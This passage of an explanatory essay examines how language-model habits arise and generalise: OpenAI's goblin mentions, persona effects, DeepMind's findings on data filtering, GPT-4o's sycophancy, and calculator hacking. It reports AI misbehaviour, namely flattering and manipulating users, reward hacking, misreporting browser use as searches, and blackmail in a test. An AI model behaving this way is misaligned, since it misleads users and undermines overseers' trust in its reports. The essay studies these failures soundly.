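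How far the habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. A model that learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while models that learned it under some of the more unusual prompts mostly showed it only under the prompt they were trained with. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a *default persona*, the character a model has without special instructions, which they think also influences its behaviour when it plays other characters. Training that changes the default persona should therefore change the model's behaviour everywhere.

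Researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour learned in fine-tuning tended to be limited to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. Without the first step, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the playful prompt than under the others. With it, the gap was 51.3 points. The gap for flattery shrank much more, from 26.0 points to 5.6.

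The habit also seems to depend on different parts of the input in different models. In models that had kept the habit local, goblins became much rarer when the researchers replaced the trained model's internal activity at the system prompt with the untrained model's. In the "helpful assistant" model, the replacement had this effect instead at the marker that opens every answer, which is the same under all prompts.

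These results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In the small models, goblins appeared mostly in responses to the playful prompt, and in OpenAI's models the habit was far stronger inside the Nerdy personality than outside it. But responses outside that personality were so numerous that they still contained a third of all the goblins, and reusing such responses as training examples could then strengthen the habit. The experiment doesn't reproduce OpenAI's training, however, because the goblin models learned by imitation and were never rewarded for the word.

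Zhao and colleagues also tested whether penalizing changes to a reference persona during training could contain such habits. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate.

### Why filtering the data often fails

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that trying to remove a habit by deleting every example of it from the training data often works surprisingly poorly. The company's interpretability team had already found, in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

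The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, it doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They trained copies of the model from before fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts, with answers from different "teacher" models. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, which had none of the three traits.

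When a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, the copy still doubted the date and blackmailed. It did both less when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Both traits therefore came mainly from the teacher's answers. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

The team then looked for the answers that caused these behaviors. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two teachers' answers mentioned a date. When the team replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's in only those cases, the doubts about the date disappeared. Deleting those cases instead changed almost nothing. The team found the same pattern for blackmail when it replaced or deleted the 540 cases in which an answer involved role-play.

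Deleting an example removes some evidence for a trait without adding any against it. The copy still learned from more than 9,000 other Gemini answers and may have inferred what kind of assistant would write that way. Those answers may also have contained milder forms of the trait that the filter missed. Replacing the examples showed the copy a different way to behave in the situations where the trait would appear. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept a preference that their later training never contradicted.

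The team found it easier to rule out some explanations than to find the right one. *Subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes between models through unrelated data, normally requires both models to start from the same weights, and these two didn't. Blackmail also seemed to have many sources. Using Gemini's answers in only 89 cases where a teacher had refused a request, less than 1% of the data, increased it.

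Mentions of goblins are easier to filter out than doubts about the date, because a program can find every instance of a word. But such a filter leaves behind other playful answers by a model that has the habit, and a list of only goblins and gremlins would have missed the raccoons and pigeons. Google DeepMind's results suggest that OpenAI would do better to replace such answers with ones from a model without the habit. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, too early to show whether its filter worked.

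### When users' approval became a reward

A year before the goblin investigation, a faulty reward had more serious effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

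OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

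Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In a hypothetical case, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a candid one. One new signal scores the flattering answer 0.15 higher than the candid one, and another scores it 0.1 higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

The model could get approval more easily through flattery than through good answers, much as the cleaning robot could get dust more easily from the potted plant. This wasn't a conflation of reward and value, because approval is a by-product of a good answer, not a step towards one.

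The sycophancy got through several checks. OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of their response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. An answer that wins approval through flattery does well in both the trial and the reward. The expert testers' impressions were more informative because they didn't depend on that signal.

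GPT-4o's flattery took many forms. It may have been a collection of habits, such as praising plans and agreeing with complaints, or the model may have worked out what each user wanted to hear. Researchers could test this by mentioning in passing that a user admires people who contradict them, without instructing the model to disagree. A model that seeks approval should then disagree more often, while one with a habit of flattery should behave as before. OpenAI's accounts report no such test.

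### Searches that were really sums

GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this *calculator hacking* and classifies it as reward hacking. A model could learn the habit if training rewarded using the browser without checking whether the search had contributed anything, but neither OpenAI's report nor the research paper behind it identifies the reward responsible.

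If such a reward existed, it was misspecified. The habit could also have come from a well-specified reward, if searching helped on most training tasks and the model learned to open the browser for every question. Scoring some of the fake searches with the original reward would distinguish these explanations, since they would score well only if the reward was misspecified.

The habit persisted in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to look for it in samples of real conversations. They found it in 11.0 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4.

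Williams and colleagues also tried to predict such rates before release by taking old conversations, removing the last response and having the new model write another. In retrospect, they found that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But for GPT-5.4, the method predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twenty-first of the real figure. They attributed most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A habit that depends on a tool may not appear if the simulated tool works differently.

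OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which implies a purpose that the counts don't establish. A model that had only learned to begin difficult answers by opening the browser could produce the same fake searches. To show that the model meant to avoid citations, researchers would have to vary whether citations were required and see whether the searches changed too.

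### What developers' reports can establish

Developers can measure their models' habits on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, enough to count behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 responses. Developers can also follow a habit from one model to the next and inspect the rewards. Outsiders can do only part of this. Arena, a site that compares AI models, plotted how often OpenAI's models used creature words when run without the instruction that suppressed them, but nobody outside the company could have found the Nerdy reward from that plot.

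It is hard for a developer to show what caused a habit, because a new release usually changes many things at once. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o episode an early assessment. Behaviour also varies while a model is in use, and for the kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the typical variation during one model's release was larger than the typical change from that model to the next. Changes to system prompts may account for some of this variation. A rise in misbehaviour after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new model's training caused it.

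A controlled comparison would train two copies of the same model identically, except that only one would receive the suspect reward. For GPT-4o, that reward would be the thumbs-up signal. For the goblins, a third copy could train with the Nerdy reward but without reused answers, which would show how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

Published cases also can't show how common such habits are. "Goblin" is a conspicuous word, and OpenAI included it in the first investigation only because one researcher happened to notice it. A slight tendency to agree too readily could affect far more conversations without anyone noticing.

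Fixing a habit may not reveal its cause. OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the training data in the same clean-up, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that alone wouldn't show which change had worked.
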